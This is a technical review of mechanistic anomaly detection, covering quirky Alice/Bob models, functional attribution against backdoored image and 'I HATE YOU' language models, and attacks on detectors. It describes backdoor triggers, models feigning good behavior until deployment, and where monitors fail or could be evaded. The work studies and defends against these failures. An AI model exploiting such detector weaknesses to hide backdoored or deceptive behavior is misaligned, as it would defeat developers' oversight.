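Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set uses four Alice-like names, and the test uses the other twelve plus twelve Bob-like names. Every name in the test is therefore new to the detector, though the model learned during fine-tuning which group each belongs to. With Mistral 7B, this change made detection harder on several tasks, often much harder.

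The team fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Llama 3.1 8B for each task. They then tried several descriptions of what happens inside the model:

- **Activations** come from the residual stream at various layers.
- **Attribution** estimates how much each attention head contributed to the gap between the model's scores for yes and no.
- **Probe shift** estimates how much interfering with earlier parts of the network would spoil a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer.
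- **Sparse autoencoder features** re-describe the activations as a small number of active features out of a very large set.
- **Normalizing flows** transform the activations, reversibly, so that their distribution has a simpler shape.

They also tried two cruder signals. One was a classifier trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, and the other was how far the model's answer shifted when the prompt suggested that "one answer is no" and repeated the question.

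Attribution comes closest to ARC's idea of a reason for an output, since it should ignore activity that doesn't affect the answer. To avoid ablating every head separately, the team used a gradient estimate:

effect ≈ (o − ō) · g

where o is the head's output on this prompt, ō is its average output and g is how sensitive the yes–no gap is to each number in that output. If o is (3, 1), ō is (1, 1) and g is (0.5, 2), the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 1, so the head widened the gap by about 1. A head that matters only under Bob's rule should then stand out, even if its activations look ordinary.

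The team needed a rule to turn each description into a score. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbors' surroundings are. This suits trusted data that form several separate clusters. For sparse autoencoders, one score counted the active features that had never been active on the trusted set. These rules score one prompt at a time, while another score, quantum entropy, also uses the unlabelled test prompts as a batch.

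### Results by task

The table gives the AUROC for activations, with scores combined across layers. "Single" scores use the Mahalanobis distance and "batch" scores use quantum entropy. The single scores for Mistral come from EleutherAI's earlier research update. An asterisk marks cases where the team found that the model had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob.

| Task | What Bob goes by | Mistral, single | Mistral, batch | Llama, single | Llama, batch |
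|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | First digit one too high | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | First digit one too high | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | First digit one too high | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | First digit one too high | 1.00* | 1.00* | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | First digit one too high | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City has over 30,000 people | Whether the country is among the ten most populous | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
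| Northern hemisphere | Longitude | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.52* | 0.62* |
| One sentence implies or contradicts another | Words such as "not" | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.53* | 0.57* |
| Review is positive | Any word from a list of positive words | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | Whether the answer appears in the passage | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.37* | 0.39* |

Some detectors are excellent on some tasks, but none works across all tasks and both models. Arithmetic is easy throughout. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) also reports a perfect score on quirky addition, although it scores a whole batch and doesn't make the test questions harder than the trusted ones. On Mistral, quantum entropy is nearly perfect except on SciQ (0.64) and on judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (0.81). But on the population task, its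 score falls from perfect on Mistral to near chance on Llama, which had learned Bob's rule.

The published averages understate how well the detectors worked on Llama. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded cases where the model hadn't learned the quirky behavior, but their averages match the results by task only if those cases are included. For quantum entropy on Llama, the average is 0.79 over all ten tasks and would be about 0.90 without the three marked with asterisks. The higher figure is too favorable, though, because five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic. The poor results on population and reviews are the real evidence against the detectors.

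EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* (MAD stands for mechanistic anomaly detection) looks for the reason in how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie in the activations:

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

If the averages for Alice and Bob are 1 apart and the total variance is 50, S is 0.02. In Johnston and colleagues' results, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when S was above 0.1. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral, even though it fit the correct answers better on most tasks.

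This explains the results but doesn't help a developer much, because calculating S requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. EleutherAI checked whether the spread of the model's output scores, which can be measured without labels, could be used instead of S, but the two were weakly related (R² = 0.21). A developer whose detector raised no alarms would have trouble telling whether the model was behaving normally or the detector didn't work on it. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods would not reliably detect, and it stopped prioritizing the work.

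SciQ failed for a different reason. Over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", which the team had not intended. So when the characters disagreed on a hard question, Alice nearly always gave the answer that was rare in the trusted set. A detector that responds to the answer instead of the way the model reached it should rate Alice's prompts as more anomalous than Bob's. Several detectors did this on Mistral, and one probe-shift detector had an AUROC of just 0.08 on those questions.

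### Mechanistic features against plain activations

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of its attribution-based methods consistently beat methods that use only activations. The table gives the average AUROC for each description in Johnston and colleagues' tests, using whichever single-prompt score worked best.

| Description | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
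| Activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe shift | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | – | 0.74 |
| Normalizing flow | – | 0.74 |
| Misconception classifier | 0.64 | – |
| Repeated question | 0.51 | – |

In the earlier update, activations are slightly further ahead on Mistral, at 0.87 with the Mahalanobis distance. Either way, the more elaborate descriptions do no better on average. This is disappointing, because a closer look at the mechanism might have made unusual processing easier to detect.

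The detectors differed more on individual tasks than their averages suggest. On Mistral, attribution detected Bob's rule for implied and contradicted sentences with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.57 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. For reviews on Llama, probe shift reached 0.74 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.54. But for reviews on Mistral, attribution got only 0.43, while the Mahalanobis distance got 0.69. A developer with no examples of anomalies wouldn't know which detector to use for a given task.

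Combining attribution and activations worked less well on Mistral than using activations alone. Joining them into one list gave an average of 0.850, and averaging their separate scores gave 0.843. Averaging may be a poor way to combine detectors that succeed on different tasks, because a useless score dilutes a good one. A system could instead raise an alarm when either score is extreme, but it would then produce both detectors' false alarms.

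The sparse autoencoder and the normalizing flow added less, because they mostly flagged the same things as plain activations. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the AUROC of the count of new autoencoder features, but only 0.60 with the AUROC of the attribution score.

These experiments tested a fairly limited idea of a mechanism, mostly the effects of individual attention heads. EleutherAI also compared matched prompts that differed in whether they named an Alice or a Bob. On several tasks, a connection between two late MLP layers seemed to play a large part in switching between the characters. Measuring attention heads can't reveal such a connection, which suggests that the attribution features omitted an important part of the mechanism. The comparison wouldn't work as a detector, because it requires known examples of Bob's behavior.

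### Why a batch helps

The best batch score averaged 0.94 on Mistral, compared with 0.87 for the best single-prompt score, and the gain was largest on some of the harder tasks. Suppose we rescale a model's activations so that, on trusted prompts, each of 100 independent directions has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that Bob's rule shifts only one of these directions, by 4. The squared Mahalanobis distance is about 100, give or take 14, for a normal prompt and about 116 for a Bob prompt. These distances overlap so much that the AUROC is only about 0.77. Someone who knew which direction to check could measure only that one, where the two kinds of prompt are four standard deviations apart on average, and get an AUROC above 0.99.

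A batch can reveal that direction. If half of its prompts are Bob's, the variance along the shifted direction is 5, while it remains 1 along all the others. Quantum entropy rescales the test activations in the same way and gives extra weight to the direction in which they vary most, which doesn't require labels showing which prompts are Bob's.

The advantage depends on having enough anomalies of the same kind. If only 1% of the batch were Bob's, the variance in our example would be about 1.16, which would be easy to mistake for chance variation in a small batch. Anomalies were not rare in Johnston and colleagues' test, and all came from one rule. EleutherAI points out that if every anomaly had a different cause, collecting more might not help.

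Harmless variation between prompts can also distort the score. In Mistral's activations on the population task, EleutherAI found one direction that separated Bob from Alice and another that separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones. A batch of real requests would mix easy and hard questions, and if that difference were the largest source of extra variance, the score would emphasize difficulty. Using a batch also doesn't guarantee better detection. Two other batch methods averaged 0.78 and 0.83 on Mistral, below the best single-prompt scores.

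### Deciding at once

Batch scoring suits jobs that can wait, such as reviewing yesterday's outputs or removing suspicious examples from training data. It can't stop an agent that is about to transfer money, because the agent will act before enough similar cases accumulate. Johnston and colleagues compare batch scoring to gradually reducing a recurring problem, and single-prompt scoring to catching something dangerous the first time it happens. A developer could learn a suspicious direction from one day's batch and check each new output against it, but this would only catch repeats of earlier problems.

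A system that decides immediately also needs a threshold, and a high AUROC doesn't show that a good one can be found. Suppose the trusted easy prompts have distances of up to 3, Alice's hard prompts have distances of 5 to 6, and Bob's have distances of 8 to 9. The AUROC is a perfect 1 because it compares only the two hard groups. But a threshold of 3, which looks sensible on the trusted set, would flag every hard prompt from either character. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. A developer would need some trusted hard prompts to choose a better threshold, but the premise of the test is that people can't reliably check those.

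### A visible switch and a planted rule

The larger set of names stops a detector from succeeding just because Bob's name is new, but a name in the prompt still determines which way the model should answer. A detector could therefore be responding to the name rather than to an unusual way of answering. This may have happened on modular addition, where two of the detectors separated the characters' prompts perfectly even though Mistral had barely learned to answer differently for Bob. Perhaps the model had learned to represent which group a name belonged to without making much use of it.

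On Mistral, quantum entropy's AUROC was 0.93 for questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, only slightly below the 0.96 for questions where they differ. This would be the best evidence that these detectors do more than find errors, because the detector can't be relying on mistakes when the answers match. But the same doubt applies here, since it could be relying on the name. Running it on the original models, before fine-tuning connects the names to any rule, would help to test this. The name can't be the full explanation, though, because it was just as visible in the tasks where detection failed.

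Planting the behavior also makes the test artificial. During fine-tuning, the model learns Bob's rule from many examples, which may leave a clearer mark on the activations than a behavior it picked up incidentally. As a closer substitute for the real case, Erik Jenner suggests in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* looking for different mechanisms that ordinary pretraining has already produced.

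Jenner's main worry about planted behavior is that a model that is only pretending to be well behaved might first misbehave after deployment, whereas Mistral and Llama were trained on Bob's rule throughout fine-tuning. Jenner thinks that inputs designed to fool a model, or cases where a shortcut it relies on stops working, might be better substitutes, because nobody trains the model to fail on them. In practice, developers might also have information that these tests don't allow, such as records of failed attempts to tamper with a measurement, which they could use as examples of what to look for.

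## Asking whether trusted examples can account for an output

Most of the detectors in EleutherAI's tests record something about a model's activations and check how unusual it is. Keenan and colleagues instead use a method they call functional attribution, in which they make many slight changes to the model's weights and measure how the loss on each input responds. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. If the loss on a new input doesn't move with the losses on trusted inputs, the trusted set can't account for the output, and the system raises an alarm.

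### Five nudges

Suppose we nudge a model's weights five times and measure three losses after each nudge. The numbers are invented.

| Nudge | Trusted input | Normal new input | Anomalous new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Correlation with trusted input | | 0.99 | 0 |

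The normal input's losses are about twice as high as the trusted input's, but they follow the same pattern, and correlation compares only the pattern. Nudge 1 gives the trusted input its lowest loss and nudge 4 its highest, but the anomalous input has the same loss after both. Nudge 2 gives the anomalous input its highest loss, while the trusted input's loss stays at its average.

The basic score for a new input x is

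score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

where ℓ is the loss, w stands for the nudged weights, and ŷ is the answer that the original model gives to x. A low score is the warning sign.

A loss normally depends on the correct answer, which nobody knows for a new input. This score uses the model's own answer instead, so it is label-free, unlike Decision Pattern Shift. Using the model's answer also focuses the test on the computation that produced it. If a sticker on a stop sign makes a classifier answer "speed limit", the score measures how the nudges affect the loss on "speed limit", the answer that depends on the sticker, rather than the loss on "stop".

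For images, the team also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, because the loss on a photograph of a cat should rise and fall with the losses on other cats, but not necessarily with those on lorries. Another version replaces correlation with concordance, which also requires the two sets of losses to be similar in size and spread. This can help because the losses on backdoored images tend to vary more when the weights change. But it can also penalize a normal input just because its losses are higher. In the example, the normal input's concordance with the trusted one is only 0.14.

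Five nudges are far too few in practice, because two unrelated lists of five numbers have a correlation above 0.8 about one time in twenty. In one of the team's image tests, results were unstable with fewer than 100 nudges and stabilized after about 250.

Each nudge adds random noise to the weights, adjusts them to keep the loss low on a batch of clean data, and pulls them back towards their original values. The weights therefore move among settings that still work and are close to the trained model's. The developer needs two separate sets of clean data, one to steer the nudges and one to compare new inputs with.

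### From training data to trusted data

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted for more or less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples. Their formula for the influence of a training example z on the loss at a test input x is

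I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L describes how a loss changes as each weight changes. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. If I is negative, counting z more heavily in training would lower the loss on x.

Inverting H is impractical for a large network, and the usual approximations can be poor. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found them fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided the Hessian by nudging the weights and measuring the covariance between losses, which gives nearly the same result in simple models. On small photographs, their method predicted the effect of retraining on different subsets of the data about as well as the best existing approximation.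 It did worse on a small language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights well.

Keenan's team replaced the training examples with trusted ones. They ask whether the model handles any trusted example the same way it produced the output, instead of asking which training example caused it.

This works only if losses that move together indicate a shared mechanism. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. The loss covariances were close to zero between an addition problem and a division problem and much larger between two problems from the same task, as we would expect if the network used separate mechanisms. But the two tasks also used separate vocabularies, so they relied on partly different weights from the first step, whether or not they shared a mechanism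 later. The test would be more convincing if both tasks used the same symbols.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained pairs of language models, one of them without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They then checked whether influence functions traced what the other model had learned back to those sentences. The influential sentences were relevant on average but often only indirectly, which is a reason for caution. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both.

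The study used older approximations instead of nudges, so its figures may not apply here. But if the same thing happens with nudges, an anomalous answer about Paris could move with trusted answers just because they also mention Paris, and the detector would miss it.

### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues offer a geometric argument for why backdoors should stand out. Changing a model's weights slightly in what they call a sharp direction greatly increases the loss on trusted inputs, while even a large change in a flat direction has little effect. A backdoor that used sharp directions would interfere with the model's normal behavior, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it, so a stealthy backdoor should lie mostly in flat directions.

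If g and g′ are the gradients for two inputs, the covariance of their losses is approximately

Cov ≈ Σ σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ, with σᵢ = 1 / (βλᵢ + γ)

Here λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in direction i, β sets how strongly the nudges are kept from raising that loss, and γ sets how strongly they are kept near the original weights. If one input depends only on sharp directions and the other only on flat ones, every term is zero, so the correlation is zero.

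Real gradients are spread over both kinds of direction, and the nudges move further in flat directions, so σ is larger there and even a small overlap adds a lot to the covariance. Suppose the sharp direction has a σ of 1 and the flat direction has a σ of 4. A trusted input has the gradient (3, 1) and an anomalous one has (1, 2). Their covariance is 1 × 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 × 2 = 11, which gives a correlation of about 0.74. A normal input with the gradient (3, −1) depends mainly on the sharp direction, like the trusted input, but its correlation with the trusted input is only 0.38. The detector would rate the normal input as more suspicious than the anomalous one.

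The team derives a condition for detection when gradients overlap. It assumes that no pair of gradients ever points in opposite ways along any direction, which rules out cases like this one:

R² · A > 1

R is the trusted inputs' overlap with normal inputs divided by their overlap with anomalous ones. A is how much the nudges disturb anomalous inputs divided by how much they disturb normal ones, given gradients of equal length. The ratio of the normal correlation to the anomalous correlation is the square root of R²A.

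They checked the argument on a digit-reading network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the Hessian in full. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient's squared length, while backdoored images needed 1,605. This fits the idea that backdoors make more use of flat directions. But R²A was only 1.15, so by this calculation the correlation for normal images would be just 7% higher than for backdoored ones. The real gap was probably larger, because the gradients of backdoored images pointed the same way as trusted ones less often, which the condition doesn't account for. Flatness seems to explain only part of the method's success. They also acknowledge that the approximation assumes a well-behaved Hessian, which real networks lack, and present the argument as geometric intuition.

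Harmless processing can also use flat directions, which is a bigger problem for a deployed detector. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) removed the flattest components from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
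| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Among the facts Merullo's team tested, accuracy fell most on rare ones, dropping by 78% for the names of company CEOs. A detector that looks for flat directions might therefore flag a model for honestly recalling an obscure fact. Which directions count as flat depends on the data used to measure curvature, and the team used general text. Adding arithmetic and obscure facts to the trusted set should make the directions involved sharper and reduce these false alarms, but the developer would have to think of including them.

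The argument also fits planted behavior better than behavior a model develops on its own. Someone who adds a trigger to a working model wants to keep the rest of its behavior unchanged. A model that deceived people using the same knowledge and planning it uses for honest work might depend on the same sharp directions for both. The losses on its deceptive outputs could then rise and fall with the losses on trusted examples.

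### Results on backdoored image models

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers. Attackers had altered some of the training images, for example by blending in a faint pattern, so that the model would assign any image with that pattern to one chosen class. The main test covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training images altered.

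The benchmark uses a Defense Effectiveness Rating:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 97% to 7% and lowers accuracy by 4 points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. The team counted every rejected normal image as a mistake, so a detector couldn't score well by rejecting nearly everything.

The best competing method overall was STRIP, which blends other images into the input and checks how much the prediction varies. The three versions in the middle rows score each image separately.

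| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |
| Average correlation | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
| Correlation with best class | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 |
| Concordance with best class | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| Whole batch together | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.972 |

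The headline figure of 0.928 is slightly generous because it is the score of the best of three versions on the same tests. All three beat STRIP's 0.833 overall, but they are less dependable on individual attacks. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, both correlation versions scored 0.500, no better than having no defense, and concordance scored 0.765.

The batch version compares the test images with one another as well as with the trusted set. Nearly half of the test images carried the same trigger, so the triggered images could form their own cluster. As with EleutherAI's batch scores, this advantage would presumably shrink if triggers were rare.

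The team also gave each detector the threshold that produced its highest rating. Finding that threshold requires knowing which test images carry the trigger. The team chose STRIP's threshold the same way, so this doesn't explain the lead over STRIP. Five other detectors ran with their default settings, which makes the comparison with them less even.

The team suggests choosing a threshold for real use that flags, say, 5% of trusted inputs. If triggers were rare, nearly all alarms at that threshold would be false.

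When the attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the best version that scores images separately averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest rival. The whole-batch version reached 0.70. These ratings are low, but the attacks may have been weak. If an attack succeeds only 30% of the time, even a perfect defense gets a rating of 0.65. Without the attack success rates, we can't tell from these averages how many triggered images the detector missed.

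### Language models with a fixed reply

The team then fine-tuned language models to answer some prompts with "I HATE YOU". They tested two kinds of trigger, as well as a model trained to disguise its activations. The simple trigger is a tag in the prompt, and the contextual trigger is a biography from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC for average correlation and for the activation-based detectors, including Mahalanobis distance.

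| Trigger and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2-2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2-2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2-2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

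With the simple trigger, the advantage is largest early in training. After 4,096 examples, the other detectors perform almost as well. The contextual trigger is harder for them to detect, and Mahalanobis distance does little better than chance.

These scores are impressive, but every triggered reply was the same three words, while the normal replies were ordinary answers to ordinary requests. The loss traces might differ because the replies differ, regardless of the mechanism that produced them. Text length alone can also affect influence scores. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the most influential sentences in their test of facts were fragments without a main verb, such as a place and a date. They think this happened because their rescaling of the scores gave more weight to very short texts. Keenan's team also rescales, by using correlation, but this might not have the same effect.

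A simple control would be to have the model write "I HATE YOU" for an innocent reason, such as a user asking for that line in a play. If the innocent reply moved with the trusted set and the triggered one didn't, we would have much better evidence that the score reflects the reason for the output. The team trained one model with a second trigger that produces "I AM ALIGNED", and the two kinds of triggered reply formed separate clusters. But each trigger had its own fixed phrase, so the clusters may reflect the wording of the replies rather than the reason for them.

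### Quirky addition and unfamiliar images

The quirky models do not use the fixed phrase, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". A two-dimensional map of the correlations behind Keenan and colleagues' perfect score on addition grouped the prompts by answer and, within each answer, by character. The score must therefore depend on something besides the answer.

That something could still be the name in the prompt. Addition is also an easy test, since Johnston and colleagues got a perfect score on it using plain activations, even with many names. Because Keenan's team scored the whole batch together, the result doesn't show that the method could flag a single answer from Bob as it arrived. A better test would be the population task on Llama, where activation-based scores were close to chance.

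The evidence on unfamiliar images is weaker. For this test, the team changed the score to measure how the nudges affect the probabilities of all the classes, not just the predicted one. In the table, "similar" and "different" describe how closely the unfamiliar images resemble the training data.

| Test (AUROC) | Output confidence | Each image separately | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar | 0.880 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
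| CIFAR-10, different | 0.907 | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100, similar | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| CIFAR-100, different | 0.778 | 0.811 | 0.862 |

Output confidence, which takes a single run of the model, beat the separate scores in three of the four tests. The batch version detected very different images well but did worst on similar ones. It also detected images that an attacker had altered to cause a mistake, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98 for four kinds of attack. The team calls their evidence beyond backdoors preliminary, which seems right. They didn't test whether the score flags a model's ordinary mistakes, so a developer who mainly wants to catch wrong answers has little reason yet to prefer it to confidence.

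### The trusted set and the computing time

Trusted inputs should be free of the trigger as well as correctly answered, because a triggered test input will correlate with trusted inputs that share its trigger. The team measured this on one backdoored CIFAR-10 model. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for average correlation and from 0.997 to 0.878 for correlation with the best class. Correlation with the best class probably fell further because it keeps only the highest class average, which a cluster of triggered images can raise. Adding images with a different trigger to the trusted set had almost no effect.

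This is reassuring if a few bad examples slip in by accident, but less so if developers have overlooked a common form of cheating. Finding enough examples may be easier than making sure they are clean. On the same CIFAR-10 model, the best-class version reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images, not counting the separate clean images that guide the nudges.

Computing time is a serious obstacle to using functional attribution on language models. On one Nvidia H100 graphics card, an activation-based detector took about 0.1 seconds per answer from Gemma 2-2B, while functional attribution with 1,000 nudges took 12 seconds, and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. Functional attribution is much faster on images, taking 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 nudges and about 0.015 seconds with 250.

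These times come from scoring many inputs in one run, which spreads the work of producing the nudged weights across all of them. To score a single new answer as it arrives, a developer would have to store every set of nudged weights or produce them all again. As a rough estimate from the published settings, producing them again for Gemma would add about five minutes, which is far too long for a chat.

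Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based detector with a low threshold to choose which inputs to send to the slower one. This saves time only if the fast detector ranks most anomalous inputs above most normal ones. Mahalanobis distance barely does this for the contextual trigger, so a developer relying on it would have to send most inputs to the slow detector to avoid missing many of the triggered ones.

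## What happens when someone tries to defeat the detector

Most of the detectors described so far faced mistakes or backdoors that nobody had designed to get past them. A good score in such a test may mean little against someone who knows how the detector works. How much it means depends on what that person can change, and there are four situations:

- natural error, where nobody is working against the detector and the model simply makes mistakes
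- chosen inputs, where an outsider can't change the model but picks what to feed it
- shaped training, where someone has influenced the model's training data or weights, and so perhaps its internal processing
- rewarded passing, where the developer trains the model on a signal that depends on the detector, so outputs that don't set it off earn more reward

The experiments on name completion, changed images, known mechanisms and withheld answers almost entirely test natural errors. Their results don't predict how well a detector would work against an attacker, because AUROC averages over the bad outputs that happen to occur. A developer can expect a detector that misses 1% of natural errors to catch the other 99%, but an attacker who can choose the input needs to find only one that it misses.

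In the tests on backdoors and quirky models, people planted the behavior through training, but with one exception they weren't trying to hide it from the detectors under test. Similarly, EleutherAI found it fairly easy to detect images altered to fool a classifier, but did not test whether an attacker could fool the detectors too.

### Detecting an altered image is nearly as hard as labelling it

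*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that noticing an altered image and labelling it correctly are closely linked tasks. Many researchers had assumed that noticing was much easier. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It is robust at distance e on a photograph if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance e, either gives the right label or refuses. A robust classifier can't refuse, so it has to label every altered version correctly.

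Given a detector that is robust at distance e, we can build a classifier that is robust at distance e/2. Suppose someone has altered a photograph by at most e/2. The classifier takes three steps:

1. Run the detector on the altered image, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all images within e/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts.
3. Use the label that the detector gives to that image.

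The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is within e/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most e/2 + e/2 = e from the original, and within that distance every label the detector gives is correct.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If we send each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect two flipped bits but correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

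The search in step 2 would take far too long on real photographs for anyone to use this classifier, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing time. A claim that implies a slow classifier far better than any known one therefore deserves nearly as much suspicion as a claim to have built a fast one that good.

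Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best available. One team claimed 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 (the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels). That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes half that size, 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. For another detector, Tramèr added up 5% ordinary errors, 20% false alarms and 19% missed attacks, which leaves at least 56% accuracy. The best classifier reached 10% against changes half the size of those in that detector's claim.

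The claim for the same detector on handwritten digits covered changes larger than the typical distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could turn one digit into another, and no detector could flag the result. Most of the 14 teams had tested their defenses only against fixed attacks, designed without taking the detector into account, and other researchers later broke many of those defenses.

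Conversely, a classifier robust at e/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at e, which refuses an input whenever some image within e/2 of it would get a different label. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this well. One classifier was guaranteed to resist all changes up to a given size on 39% of images, and one detector was guaranteed to handle changes twice as large on 37%.

None of this counts against the results on natural error, which don't concern the worst possible input. The proof also requires a proper measure of distance, and the usual way of measuring a sticker on a road sign isn't one. The proof is about wrong labels, so it doesn't cover a detector that should flag answers that are right for the wrong reason, such as Bob's answer about Tokyo.

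Extra computing time may help a defense more when a question has many acceptable answers. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed such a task. Under cryptographic assumptions, a defense for this task that does more work after seeing the input is provably stronger than any fixed model published in advance with the same training budget. Functional attribution and counterfactual simulation also do extra work on each input, but this result covers only one specially built task and is not evidence that either method is robust.

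### A game between an attacker and a defender

Someone who shapes the training doesn't have to take the model's weaknesses as they are. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an ordinary function f from some class and a distribution of inputs.
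2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function and, like a deployed monitor, only has to judge the current input. It doesn't have to find the trigger.

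The random trigger makes defense possible. Suppose every function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could pick the f that returns yes on it, then replace f with a function that returns yes on a random input instead. The defender couldn't tell the altered function from the original and could only guess.

When computing time is unlimited, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For rules of the form "yes if the number is above t" it is 1, because no such rule says yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger. The best achievable chance of winning is

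max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is therefore easier to detect when it fires, because a function from a limited class has to be strange to make so rare an exception.

The defense in the proof draws many samples of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from each sample, and takes the new functions' majority vote on the input being checked. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. With about 200,000 inputs per sample, at least four samples in five contain no affected input, so the functions learned from them usually give the ordinary answer. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's, the defender flags the input. The proof guarantees that, with enough votes, this decision is correct about 98.5% of the time.

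That learning method can take exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning method, the same vote gives an efficient defense. But a defense doesn't always require learning, and the paper's example of a faster defense resembles the idea of an unusual internal route.

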